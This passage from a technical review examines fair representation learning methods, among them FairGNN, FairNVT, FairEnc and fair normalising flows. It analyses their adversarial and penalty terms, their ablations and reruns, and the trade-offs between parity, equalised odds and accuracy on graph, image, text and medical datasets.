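In an extreme case, the true groups can have very different acceptance rates even when the estimated groups have the same rate. Suppose two groups are the same size and the estimator correctly identifies 80% of each. Among the people it places in group 1, the classifier accepts half of those from each true group. Among those it places in group 0, the classifier accepts every misplaced member of group 1 and 37.5% of the true members of group 0. Both estimated groups then have an acceptance rate of 50%, but the true rates are 60% for group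 1 and 40% for group 0. The results table shows only small gaps between the true regions on Pokec, so nothing this severe happened there.

### Why a linear adversary might need the penalty

The adversary theorem requires the best possible adversary, but the adversary in the experiments is linear. A linear adversary with a cross-entropy loss can do no better than guessing if and only if the average Z is the same in both groups. Since FairGNN's head is also linear, its average log-odds, w·Z + b, are then equal across the groups, but the shares of people above the threshold may still differ.

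Suppose everyone in group 0 has log-odds of −1, while half of group 1 has log-odds of 1 and the other half −3. The average is −1 in both groups. At a threshold of 0, the classifier accepts nobody in group 0 and half of group 1, but if Z contains only these log-odds, the linear adversary detects no difference between the groups. The average scores still differ because the sigmoid function is curved. They are 0.27 for group 0 and 0.39 for group 1, so the covariance penalty would push them closer together.

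This suggests a reason to combine the terms besides convergence. The linear adversary equalises average log-odds and the penalty equalises average scores, so each can penalise differences that the other does not. Both terms together still match only averages. An adversary with a hidden layer or a penalty on whole score distributions might make the other term unnecessary, but Dai and Wang tested neither.

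### The ablation and the weights

Dai and Wang tested whether FairGNN needs both terms. On Pokec-z, they removed the adversary and the covariance penalty one at a time, running each version five times. With either term alone, the gap was well below the plain network's but well above the full method's. This is direct evidence that combining the terms can help, but it covers only one dataset, and they charted the averages without printing the values. The experiment also doesn't test their reason for adding the penalty, which would require comparing how much the gap varies between runs with and without it.

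Dai and Wang swap the meanings of α and β partway through the paper, so anyone repeating the experiment has to be careful with the weights. In the full loss, α multiplies the covariance penalty and β the adversary's loss, but the later analysis of different weights reverses them. The main results follow the first convention, with α = 100 and β = 1 for the GCN, and α = 2 and β = 0.1 for the GAT.

In tests of different weights with the GAT on Pokec-z, raising the penalty weight consistently reduced the gap. Raising the adversary weight reduced it at first and then increased it. Dai and Wang attribute the later increase to the difficulty of optimising the classifier when the adversary dominates. They recommend penalty weights between 5 and 20 and adversary weights between 0.001 and 0.01, but their own GAT settings lie outside both ranges, so the recommendation is at best a starting point for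 tuning.

### Later reruns

Other researchers have often measured larger gaps for FairGNN. Wo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, compared it with their own method, Fair-ICD, on Pokec-n. With a GCN, FairGNN reduced the gap only from 3.75 points to 3.29, with a standard deviation of 2.95 over five runs. Given that spread, at least one run must have had a gap above 5 points, well above the plain GCN's average. Accuracy fell from 68.6% to 67.4%. With two other types of graph network, the average gap changed by about 0.1 points, up in one case and down in the other.

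The table compares these results with Sasaki's and with those in *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Bridging the Fairness Divide* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2024). All the results are for Pokec-n, and the plain network is always a GCN.

| Source | Features per user | Parity gap, plain (points) | Parity gap, FairGNN (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Wang | 59 | 9.6 | 0.8 |
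| Zhan and colleagues | 59 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Wo and colleagues | 266 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Dong and colleagues | 265 | 14.7 | 8.1 |
| Sasaki, 6,185 users | 266 | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| Sasaki, 66,569 users | 266 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

The plain network's gap ranges from 2.2 to 14.7 points, so these experiments differ in much more than their version of FairGNN. Both FairGNN results below one point come from data with 59 features per user, and all the larger ones come from data with about 265. More features may give the encoder more ways to infer region, but six results are too few to separate this from other differences, such as Sasaki training on 60% of the users rather than on 500 labels.

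FairGNN's performance also varies between datasets. Dong and colleagues found that it reduced the gap on Pokec-z from 10.4 points to 2.1. On German Credit, a small graph of bank clients, it reduced the gap from 32.4 to 14.2, but the AUC fell from 67% to 53%, little better than chance. Across Sasaki's nine graphs, FairGNN reduced the gap on five and increased it on four. In an earlier rerun, *FairEdit* (2022) found that results on two credit datasets depended on the type of graph network.

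Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers choose the final model. Dai and Wang's published code trains for 2,000 epochs (passes through the data) and keeps the model from the epoch with the smallest sum of the parity gap and the gap in true-positive rates on validation users. For the GCN on Pokec-z, only epochs with at least 69% accuracy and an AUC of at least 76% qualify. Dong and colleagues instead chose settings by the lowest validation loss, and Sasaki's results in the table come from stopping at the highest accuracy.

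Choosing the model by fairness is legitimate because the test users are separate, and it can find a usable model in a run where the gap oscillates. But it requires knowing every validation user's region. Dai and Wang used a quarter of the users with a known label and region for validation. In Sasaki's large version of Pokec-z, about 6,700 users have both, so a quarter would be about 1,700. The method may therefore need far more known regions than the 200 it trains on. A plain GCN chosen by the same rule would probably also have a smaller gap, so a valid comparison has to apply the same rule to both models.

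Sasaki compared three stopping rules and estimated that, on the social networks, the rule explained 15% of the variation in the parity gap and the choice of fairness method explained 84%. The stopping rule is therefore unlikely to account for all the differences in the table. Dai and Wang warn that the version of the graph library, too, "can affect the results a lot".

### Adding a term for equal opportunity

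Zhan and colleagues extended FairGNN to target equal true-positive rates, also called equal opportunity, alongside parity. They kept both of FairGNN's fairness terms and added a copy of each that uses only people with a positive label. The new penalty is

$$\lvert \mathrm{Cov}(\tilde A, R \mid Y = 1) \rvert$$

and the new adversary tries to predict Ã from Z among the same people. Zhan and colleagues prove that equal opportunity makes this covariance zero and conclude that the penalty "effectively optimizes" it. Their theorem has the same limitation as Dai and Wang's.

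On Pokec-n, their method reduced the gap in true-positive rates to 0.75 points, compared with 2.00 for FairGNN, and the parity gap to 0.63, compared with 0.87. Accuracy was a point lower, at 68.9%. The method also includes a term that encourages similar treatment of similar people within each group, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new constraints. In an ablation on a credit dataset, removing the equal-opportunity terms widened both gaps, but so did removing the term for similar people. Some of the improvement on Pokec-n may therefore come from that term.

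### When group membership is missing or noisy

FairGNN's estimator addresses the common problem of missing sensitive attributes. Dai and Wang cite a survey in which only 14% of teenage Facebook users made their full profiles public. *fairGNN-WOD* gives the example of US lending, where regulators expect creditors to treat applicants fairly without collecting their race, religion or sex.

On Pokec-z, the gap was much larger when Dai and Wang removed the estimator and trained the fairness terms on the 200 known regions alone. With the estimator, increasing the number of known regions from 200 to 3,000 hardly changed the gap. A weaker estimator that ignored the links guessed regions with an AUC of 0.69, against 0.80 for the GCN, but the gap was only slightly larger. This fits the formulas above, in which a moderately noisy estimate weakens both fairness terms but leaves their targets unchanged.

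These experiments chose the 200 users at random, which may make the estimator's task easier than it would be in practice. Wang, Yang and colleagues point out in *Fair Graph Learning with Limited Sensitive Attribute Information* that people who disclose their group may differ from those who don't. In a male-dominated field such as software engineering, men may be more willing to state their gender, so an estimator trained on people who disclose it may be unreliable for women.

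Wang and colleagues also warn that joint training can distort the estimates. FairGNN's loss contains Ã, and training updates the estimator to lower that loss. Training could therefore shrink the covariance by changing users' estimated groups, without changing the classifier's decisions. L_est discourages this only for users whose region is known. An implementation can prevent it by stopping the gradient of the fairness terms from reaching the estimator.

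*Learning Fair Graph Neural Networks With Limited and Private Sensitive Attribute Information* (Dai and Wang, 2023) extended FairGNN to protected attributes with random noise deliberately added for privacy. One way to add this noise is to flip each person's attribute with a fixed probability before anyone collects it, so that no single record is reliable. If a quarter of the records are flipped and the penalty uses them directly, r₁ − r₀ is 0.5 and the penalty is half as strong.

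A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it. *Counterfacual Fairness for Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, 2024) trains its estimator with a "forward correction" loss, which converts each predicted probability into the probability of seeing the noisy record and compares the result with the actual record. With a flip rate of 25%, a prediction of 90% becomes 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%. The correction means the estimator can learn the true attribute from noisy data. It is much harder to apply when the errors come from people's choices about what to disclose, because the developer doesn't know the error rates.

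## Both constraints on pretrained encoders: FairNVT

FairGNN learns its encoder from scratch, so its fairness terms can change every weight below the head. Many image and text classifiers instead start from a large pretrained encoder, called the backbone. Developers often freeze it and train only a new head and some small added modules. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) constrains both the representation and the predictions in this setting. It removes information about the protected attribute with random noise instead of an adversary, so its experiments test whether acting at both levels helps but provide no evidence about adversarial training.

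### What a frozen backbone changes

Freezing the backbone saves compute and suits small datasets. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) trains only 0.24% of a model's parameters because full training on limited medical data risks severe overfitting. It uses LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices to it.

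The disadvantage of freezing the backbone is that any bias in it remains. *Fair-VPT* (2024), which trains only a few extra input vectors called prompts, identifies the pretrained backbone as a main cause of unfairness. If a developer adds only a new head, an adversary on the backbone's output cannot change that output, because the reversed gradient reaches only frozen weights. Trainable modules placed between the backbone's layers solve this problem. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025), for example, trains LoRA modules with a gradient reversal layer.

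FairNVT uses bottleneck adapters, for which *FairLangProc* (2025) gives the formula

$$\mathrm{Adapter}(h, r) = U\, g(Dh) + r$$

Here h is the output of a layer, D compresses it to fewer numbers, g is a nonlinear function and U expands the result to the original size. The residual r is a copy of the signal that bypasses the adapter. *FairLangProc* describes the bottleneck as forcing the model to discard irrelevant information, but information about the protected attribute can survive through r unless the adapter learns to cancel it.

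Training few parameters does not by itself make a model fair, as *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) also points out. When Tang and colleagues trained adapters on face photographs without a fairness term, a probe could still predict gender with 98.7% accuracy.

### How FairNVT works

FairNVT has two sets of adapters on the same frozen backbone. For images, the backbone is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. A photograph passes through the network as follows:

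1. With the task adapters active, the backbone produces a task embedding e_t, a vector of 768 numbers. With the sensitive adapters active, it produces a sensitive embedding e_s of the same size.
2. A small head predicts the protected attribute from e_s. Its loss encourages the sensitive adapters to collect information about the attribute, the opposite of what an adversary does.
3. The network shortens e_s to length C if it is longer than that, then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of Cσ to each of its numbers.
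4. The network joins e_t and the noised e_s into one representation Z, from which the task head predicts the label.

Without the limit on length, the sensitive adapters could make e_s so long that the noise hardly affected it. The full loss is

$$L_{task} + \beta_1 L_{sens} + \beta_2 L_{sep} + \beta_3 L_{out}$$

where L_sens is the sensitive head's cross-entropy and L_out is the absolute gap between the groups' mean scores. The gradient of the task loss does not reach the sensitive adapters. Training changes about 5.4 million parameters, roughly 6% of the backbone's size.

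The separation term L_sep discourages e_t from containing the same information as e_s. An earlier version of the paper used only the squared cosine similarity of the two vectors, averaged over n people:

$$L_{sep} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{e_{t,i} \cdot e_{s,i}}{\lVert e_{t,i}\rVert\, \lVert e_{s,i}\rVert}\right)^2$$

This term can be zero even if both vectors reveal gender. Suppose e_t is (1, 0) for men and (−1, 0) for women, while e_s is (0, 1) for men and (0, −1) for women. The vectors are at right angles for every person, so the cosine is always zero, but either one identifies gender perfectly. The version Tang and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* adds a term based on HSIC, which measures statistical dependence across people and so would detect the problem in this example.

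### Results on faces and biographies

Tang and colleagues tested FairNVT on CelebA, UTKFace and BIOS, a set of professional biographies from which the model predicts occupation. The attacker in the table is a probe with the same architecture as the task head, trained on the frozen Z. The equalised-odds gap is the average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. All figures are averages, and those for the image datasets are over three runs.

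| Task (protected attribute) | Method | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Equalised-odds gap (points) | Attacker accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling (gender) | No debiasing | 89.6% | 16.9 | 6.6 | 98.7% |
| | Fair-VPT | 91.6% | 13.9 | 1.8 | 98.6% |
| | FairNVT | 93.1% | 9.9 | 1.5 | 51.6% |
| Big nose (age) | No debiasing | 80.2% | 25.0 | 25.2 | 88.3% |
| | Fair-VPT | 83.1% | 17.8 | 15.1 | 87.5% |
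| | FairNVT | 82.1% | 10.9 | 1.9 | 67.6% |
| Wavy hair (gender) | No debiasing | 84.4% | 31.1 | 34.9 | 98.6% |
| | Fair-VPT | 84.6% | 31.8 | 17.5 | 98.4% |
| | FairNVT | 84.7% | 18.9 | 6.3 | 62.8% |
| UTKFace: gender (age) | No debiasing | 97.3% | 19.5 | 3.1 | 82.7% |
| | Fair-VPT | 95.3% | 19.4 | 2.0 | 74.1% |
| | FairNVT | 97.7% | 18.4 | 1.5 | 50.2% |
| BIOS: occupation (gender) | No debiasing | 72.8% | 2.0 | – | 99.6% |
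| | Adversarial fine-tuning | 76.8% | 2.1 | – | 58.4% |
| | FairNVT | 80.6% | 1.6 | – | 52.8% |

FairNVT substantially reduced the parity gap on the three CelebA tasks without lowering accuracy. The fairness terms do not explain most of the accuracy gain on "smiling", since a network with both sets of adapters but no penalty, separation term or noise was already 92.7% accurate. The comparison with Fair-VPT needs some caution, because Tang and colleagues had to reimplement it without official code and tuned every method for the highest task accuracy. Different weights could give any of the methods a smaller parity gap.

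On UTKFace, the parity gap hardly changed even though the attacker's accuracy fell to about 50%. The model predicts gender with 97.7% accuracy, so the proportion it labels male in each age group has to be close to the true proportion. Closing the 18-point gap would require it to misclassify many people it now classifies correctly. Parity is hard to defend as a target here, since the difference between the age groups mostly reflects who is in the dataset.

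Adversarial fine-tuning on BIOS made gender much harder to predict from Z but left the parity gap at about 2 points. INLP, which repeatedly trains linear probes and removes the directions they use, lowered the attacker's accuracy to 51.9% and the gap to 1.7 points. With many occupations, these gaps are small to begin with, and the differences between methods are close to the variation across runs. A clearer example is glasses detection on CelebA, where FairNVT cut the attacker's accuracy at predicting gender from 98.7% to 53.8%, but the parity gap rose from 10.8 points to 11.2.

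### The penalty reduces the gap and the noise lowers attacker accuracy

Tang and colleagues removed the parts of FairNVT one at a time on the "smiling" task, with gender as the protected attribute. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations for the parity gap. These experiments used only the cosine term for separation.

| Parity penalty | Separation | Noise | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Equalised-odds gap (points) | Attacker accuracy |
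|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 92.7% | 13.8 ± 0.6 | 2.8 | 98.4% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 93.2% | 14.6 ± 0.5 | 2.2 | 52.8% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 92.6% | 9.9 ± 0.4 | 2.4 | 53.0% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 92.9% | 10.1 ± 0.4 | 3.0 | 98.5% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 93.1% | 9.9 ± 0.3 | 1.5 | 51.6% |

Without the parity penalty, noise and separation together slightly widened the gap. With the penalty, adding noise changed the gap by only 0.2 points. In single runs from the published version, the gap was 8.6 points with the penalty alone and 9.1 with the full method.

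For "big nose", with age protected, Tang and colleagues ran all eight combinations once each. Adding the penalty reduced the gap by between 10.1 and 12.3 points, whichever other parts were present. Adding noise changed the gap by between −0.3 and +1.1 points but lowered the attacker's accuracy by 17 to 20 points. Combining the two therefore gives about the same gap as the penalty alone, whereas in FairGNN's ablation, using both terms gave a smaller gap than either alone.

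The noise may help with error rates. On "smiling", using it alongside the penalty and separation term reduced the gap in true-positive rates from 2.4 points to 0.8, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3. The separation terms contribute less. Removing the cosine term left the parity gap unchanged and raised the equalised-odds gap by 0.9 points, about as much as results varied between runs. Tang and colleagues never removed cosine and HSIC separately, so the effect of each term is unknown.

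Another experiment suggests why the noise does so little for parity. Tang and colleagues kept the parity penalty and changed what the task head received:

| Input to the task head | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Attacker accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone's output, no adapters | 90.2% | 10.5 ± 1.3 | 98.8% |
| e_t and e_s, no noise | 92.9% | 10.1 ± 0.4 | 98.5% |
| e_t and pure noise | 93.0% | 10.0 ± 0.5 | 63.7% |
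| e_t and noised e_s (FairNVT) | 93.1% | 9.9 ± 0.3 | 51.6% |

The gap is about 10 points in every row. Replacing the sensitive embedding e_s with random numbers did not change accuracy or parity, so the task head apparently relies on e_t. Adding noise to e_s cannot remove a group difference that reaches the head through e_t.

Tang and colleagues argue that the two kinds of fairness are connected, because a representation independent of the protected attribute guarantees parity. That is correct, but the attacker's accuracy would have to show that Z is close to independent. A lemma in an earlier version of the paper also states that independence guarantees equalised odds, which is false when base rates differ. In the earlier example with base rates of 30% and 60%, Z could be the decision that accepts only the positives, taking all of them in the 30% group and a random half in the 60% group.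 Z is then independent of the group, but the true-positive rates are 100% and 50%.

### Does the noise really hide gender?

The attacker's accuracy overstates how well FairNVT hides gender, because guessing gender from the classifier's decisions alone would be more accurate. On "smiling", the parity gap is 9.9 points, so such guesses would have a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.099)/2, or 55%. The trained attacker achieved only 50.9%, although it had access to everything the task head used. On UTKFace, guessing age from the decisions would give a balanced accuracy of 59%, while the attacker was right 50.2% of the time.

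More information about gender remains in e_t, to which FairNVT adds no noise. In the published version, an attacker given only e_t predicted gender with 68.3% accuracy, but one given all of Z did so with only 52.1%. Since Z contains e_t, it cannot contain less information about gender. The attacker on Z probably failed to learn because half its input was large random numbers. Tang and colleagues tried attackers with up to ten hidden layers and got similar results, but extra layers do not remove the noise from the input.

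The length limit makes it possible to check this explanation. Two shortened embeddings can be at most 2C apart, and the noise has a standard deviation of Cσ in every direction. Someone who saw only the noised e_s could therefore have a balanced accuracy of at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. FairNVT uses σ = 5 for "smiling", which gives a maximum of 58%. C does not appear in the formula, so changing it should not affect this limit. Yet when Tang and colleagues lowered C from 10 to 1 and kept σ fixed, the attacker's accuracy rose to 89.0%. The extra information must have come from e_t, which the attacker could apparently use once the noise was ten times smaller. When they restored the noise to its original size, accuracy fell back to 52.6%.

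The noise also protects e_s only if an attacker sees a single draw. Averaging k independent draws for the same photograph divides the noise by √k and raises the attacker's maximum accuracy to Φ(√k/σ), which is 92% for 50 draws. Tang and colleagues' attacker reached 92.5% with 50-draw averages, and could slightly exceed the limit because it also had e_t. A developer who releases representations, or lets people query them repeatedly, should not treat the single-draw figure as a measure of privacy.

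### FairEnc: two terms on the same representation

*FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026), a method for detecting glaucoma, combines an adversary with a mutual-information penalty. Both act on the image features, whereas the prejudice remover applies its penalty to a classifier's output. FairEnc's loss contains no output penalty, so it tests two ways of constraining one representation. It also trains the encoder instead of keeping it frozen.

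The starting point is CLIP, a model that learns to give images and matching texts similar representations. Elhabebe and colleagues continued its training on retinal scans and clinical notes from Harvard-FairVLMed, a dataset of 10,000 such pairs. They protected race, gender, ethnicity and language at once, with three additions to the usual loss:

- A text term pulls together the representations of rewritten versions of the same patient's note. A language model had removed the demographic details from these notes or replaced them with random ones.
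- A mutual-information term compares each image's features with 64 learned reference vectors and gives the closest vectors the most weight. It then penalises the mutual information between these weights and each protected attribute.
- An adversary with three shared hidden layers and a separate output for each attribute tries to predict all four attributes from the image features.

The mutual-information term uses only each group's average weights. Like the mean-based output penalties, it can therefore miss differences that a flexible adversary would detect, which is a reason to combine the term with an adversary.

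Elhabebe and colleagues removed each term and each pair of terms. They classified the scans without training a new head. The table gives the parity gap averaged over the four attributes and three runs.

| Terms in the loss | Average parity gap (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 9.9 ± 5.5 | 70.7% |
| Mutual information only | 9.4 ± 1.7 | 73.1% |
| Adversary only | 8.6 ± 5.3 | 70.3% |
| Text and mutual information | 6.4 ± 2.0 | 73.9% |
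| Text and adversary | 7.0 ± 2.3 | 75.0% |
| Mutual information and adversary | 7.8 ± 1.9 | 72.9% |
| All three | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 74.0% |

The average gap is smaller with two terms than with one, and smallest with all three. However, CLIP without any of these terms had an average gap of 7.1 points in the main comparison, lower than with any single term or with the two image terms together. Adding the adversary to the other two terms reduced the gap by 1.3 points, less than the standard deviation without the adversary. The terms may help each other, but three runs are too few to establish this. Compared with plain CLIP, the full method reduced the gap for race from 9.7 points to 3.2 but increased the gap for ethnicity from 5.3 to 7.3.

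### Sensitivity to the loss weights

In single runs of FairNVT on "smiling", the parity gap fell predictably as the parity weight increased, from 14.5 points at a weight of 0 to 9.8 at 0.3 and 5.7 at 1. Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 92.1%. The equalised-odds gap was 6.1 points at the highest weight, compared with 4.8 with no penalty. Changing the weight of the cosine term from 0 to 1 kept the parity gap between 9.8 and 10.4 points and hardly affected the attacker. Even raising σ from 5 to 100 left the parity gap at 9.2 points, while accuracy fell by about two points.

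FairEnc's results are much more erratic. The table shows the average parity gap as one weight varies and the others stay at their chosen values. The first row comes from the experiments that removed the term.

| Weight | Changing the mutual-information term | Changing the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 ± 2.3 | 6.4 ± 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 ± 2.8 | 7.9 ± 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 10.7 ± 2.1 | 9.1 ± 4.1 |
| 1 (chosen) | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 5.1 ± 1.2 |
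| 2 | 6.9 ± 2.9 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| 10 | 10.3 ± 4.5 | 9.7 ± 2.4 |

Every adversary weight except the chosen one gave a larger gap than leaving the adversary out. The same is nearly true of the mutual-information term, where a weight of 2 gave about the same gap as 0. A term that reliably reduced the gap would normally also help at half or twice its best weight. The full method's advantage may therefore depend on precise tuning, or partly on luck in the three runs at the chosen setting.

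The choice of protected attributes mattered just as much. With the same weights, the gap for race was 2.9 points when Elhabebe and colleagues protected only race, 20.5 when they also protected gender and language, and 3.2 when they protected all four attributes. They suggest the adversary and the mutual-information term interfere with each other when glaucoma rates differ widely between groups, as they do for race and language. That could explain why protecting race and language together worked badly, but not why protecting race and gender gave a gap of 13.9 points (standard deviation 10.3).

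## Removing nearly all group information: tabular data and chest X-rays

Adversarial training often leaves the protected attribute easy to predict from the representation, so experiments that use it cannot show the effect of removing nearly all group information. Parikh and colleagues tried many removal methods and ran their main experiments with normalising flows, which need no adversary. The flows brought the groups close to parity on every dataset but made error rates more unequal between groups on most of the tabular ones.

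### How fair normalising flows work

A normalising flow is an invertible neural network, which means that each output comes from exactly one input. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, train one flow per group, so the encoder has to know each person's group. They start from an estimate p_a(x) of how common each input x is in group a. Inverting the flow f_a then gives the exact density of each representation z:

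$$p_{Z_a}(z) = p_a\left(f_a^{-1}(z)\right) \left\lvert \det \frac{\partial f_a^{-1}(z)}{\partial z} \right\rvert$$

The determinant corrects for how the flow stretches or squeezes the space. The best possible adversary guesses whichever group has the higher density at z, so a developer can calculate its balanced accuracy, (1 + TV)/2, instead of training an adversary that may be weaker. The calculation is only as accurate as the density estimates. During training, a weight γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the distance between the groups' densities, and 1 − γ multiplies the task loss.

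If every feature is categorical, the encoder needs no training. Suppose records of kinds A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of group 0, and 20%, 50% and 30% of group 1. The encoder ranks the kinds by frequency within each group and gives the same code to the same rank, so the codes have shares of 50%, 30% and 20% in both groups. But the most common code stands for A in group 0 and B in group 1. If A usually has a positive label and B a negative one, that code reveals little about the label. A second version keeps more information about the label by first splitting the records by predicted label, then matching ranks within each set. The weight γ sets how often the encoder uses each version, and at γ = 1 it always uses the first, which ignores labels.

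On Adult, Balunović and colleagues compared their flow with three adversarial methods whose task accuracy was about 86%. The adversaries used in training predicted the protected attribute with 50% to 72% accuracy, but new attacks using a larger network or simple preprocessing reached 75% to 85%. With the flow, a new attacker reached 59.6%, just below the calculated limit of 61.1%, and task accuracy was 84.4%.

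### Seven tasks with altered base rates

Parikh and colleagues used five tabular datasets and two diagnoses from CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. The diagnoses were edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and the protected attribute was recorded sex.

They made four versions of each tabular dataset. One kept the natural base rates, one equalised them, and the other two left out half and three quarters, respectively, of the positive examples in the group with the lower base rate. In the Dutch census, where the task is to predict who has a high-level occupation, leaving out half widened the difference in base rates between women and men from 29 to 42 percentage points. For the X-rays, they compared the natural data with a version that left out half of the women with the diagnosis.

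The researchers did 60 X-ray runs and 1,800 tabular runs. The tabular runs varied the method, γ, the features, the density model and the random seed. After training, the researchers froze Z and trained several kinds of probe, from logistic regression to neural networks and boosted trees, on separate data. The table gives the results with half the positives dropped, first for a plain network and then for a marginally invariant flow. The probe column shows the best probe's AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

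| Task (protected attribute) | Base-rate difference (points) | Task AUC | Probe AUC | Parity gap (points) | Equalised-odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 25 | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.93 → 0.58 | 40 → 4 | 28 → 40 |
| Dutch census (sex) | 42 | 0.90 → 0.71 | 0.77 → 0.52 | 30 → 1 | 5 → 31 |
| Communities and Crime (racial make-up) | 54 | 0.85 → 0.67 | 0.79 → 0.55 | 43 → 5 | 20 → 28 |
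| Taiwan credit (sex) | 13 | 0.75 → 0.68 | 0.63 → 0.52 | 7 → 1 | 8 → 14 |
| COMPAS reoffending (race) | 30 | 0.71 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.56 | 21 → 2 | 15 → 11 |
| Edema (sex) | 10 | 0.84 → 0.83 | 0.98 → 0.62 | 15 → 1 | 10 → 5 |
| Cardiomegaly (sex) | 8 | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.98 → 0.64 | 13 → 1 | 9 → 5 |

The plain network's gap on Adult is much larger here than in other studies, partly because half of the high-earning women are missing and partly because of the decision threshold. Parikh and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.22 on Adult, chosen to maximize the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the gap was 24 points.

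### Better parity, less accurate scores

Marginal invariance reduced the parity gap to five points or less in every case, as the theory predicts. Task AUC fell by 0.07 to 0.19 on the tabular datasets. The equalised-odds gap widened on four of the five tabular datasets but narrowed on the fifth, COMPAS, and on both X-ray tasks, so near-invariance does not always make error rates more unequal.

The X-ray runs suggest why the results differ. For edema, the equalised-odds gap was 10.2 points without a flow, 1.9 at γ = 0.5 and 4.8 at γ = 0.95, while the parity gap fell from 14.7 to 7.0 and then 0.9. Cardiomegaly followed the same pattern. The plain network exaggerated the difference between the sexes, so moderate alignment brought the error rates closer together, but stronger alignment moved them apart again.

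Equal average scores also conflict with calibration, which requires, for example, that within each group 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have a positive label. When base rates differ but average scores do not, the scores must be too high for one group, too low for the other, or both. In the Dutch census, the flow's scores averaged 22 points above the true share of people with a high-level occupation for women and 22 points below it for men.

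Accuracy fell much more than parity requires. With natural base rates in the Dutch census, the two groups' error rates added up to 70 points, while the base rates imply a lower bound of about 29. In the version with half the positives dropped, Parikh and colleagues also aligned the scores directly instead of Z. The parity gap was again below one point, but the AUC was 0.81 instead of 0.71, so more than half of the flow's loss was avoidable.

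For a single task, an ideal invariant representation is as accurate as an ideal parity classifier, so the extra loss of accuracy comes from this flow. At γ = 1, the original matching rule uses no labels, which probably explains much of this extra loss. The result supports constraining the outputs when there is only one task, but it does not measure the smallest loss of accuracy that invariance requires.

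### Why the X-ray tasks lost so little

AUC fell by only 0.01 on the X-ray tasks, partly because their base rates differ less between groups. This can't be the whole reason, since base rates differ only slightly more in the Taiwan credit data, where AUC fell by 0.07.

The X-ray flows also differed in that their features were continuous and their strongest setting was γ = 0.95, which in the original formula leaves some weight on the task loss. The researchers kept only versions of the model with at least 90% of the plain network's AUC on validation data. The Dutch census result, at 79% of the plain network's AUC, would have missed that threshold.

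The flows also removed less information about sex here than in the Dutch census. A probe could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64, compared with 0.52 in the census, and some of the remaining information may have helped with the diagnosis.

Finally, sex is very easy to detect from a chest X-ray, and removing information about an attribute seems to do less damage when the attribute is easy to detect. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across eleven combinations of medical dataset and protected attribute in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. They suggest that the features that reveal a hard-to-detect attribute may be more entangled with those that reveal the disease. No experiment has distinguished between these explanations.

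### Adversaries and MMD on the same X-rays

Before settling on flows, Parikh and colleagues tried a standard adversary with gradient reversal. A probe could still predict sex from Z with an AUC of 0.95. Yet the parity gap was only 6.9 points for edema and 5.4 for cardiomegaly, about half the plain network's gap in the main experiments, though those experiments may have used different base rates. Task AUC stayed at 0.84. The adversary apparently made the decisions more equal while leaving almost all the information about sex in Z. The researchers suspect that benefits reported for adversarial methods often come from this kind of partial removal.

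They also compared 51 configurations on edema, with natural base rates and one random seed. The strict test in the last column requires probes to do little better than chance.

| Method | Settings tried | Task AUC | Probe AUC | Settings that passed the strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1 | 0.840 | 0.961 | 0 |
| Several adversaries at once | 3 | 0.812–0.828 | 0.521–0.771 | 1 |
| MMD on Z | 5 | 0.802–0.819 | 0.514–0.650 | 1 |
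| HSIC on Z | 5 | 0.774–0.818 | 0.521–0.619 | 1 |
| Normalising flow | 6 | 0.771–0.838 | 0.561–0.854 | 0 |
| Sex-blind score only | 3 | 0.825–0.829 | 0.510–0.512 | 3 |

The flows kept more accuracy at their best settings, but MMD removed more information about sex. MMD passed only when Z had two dimensions, making Z almost as compact as a score. The sex-blind method left the network's features unchanged and controlled only the score. It passed every time and lost less than 0.02 AUC. One seed is too few to rank the methods, but these results again suggest that removing information about sex from a score is easier than removing it from a rich representation.

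The choice of probe also affected the conclusions. After one method erased linear traces of sex, linear probes did no better than chance, but the best nonlinear probe had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.91.

### Aligning people with the same label

Class-conditional invariance requires Z to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same true label. Groups with more positives can still have more people with high scores. In the Dutch census, class-conditional flows had an AUC of 0.89, an equalised-odds gap of 3 points and a parity gap of 27. On Adult, the equalised-odds gap fell from 28 points to 8 while the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.86, and the parity gap was still 17. On Communities and Crime, the equalised-odds gap instead rose from 20 points to 28. The estimates there are noisy because one group has few positives.

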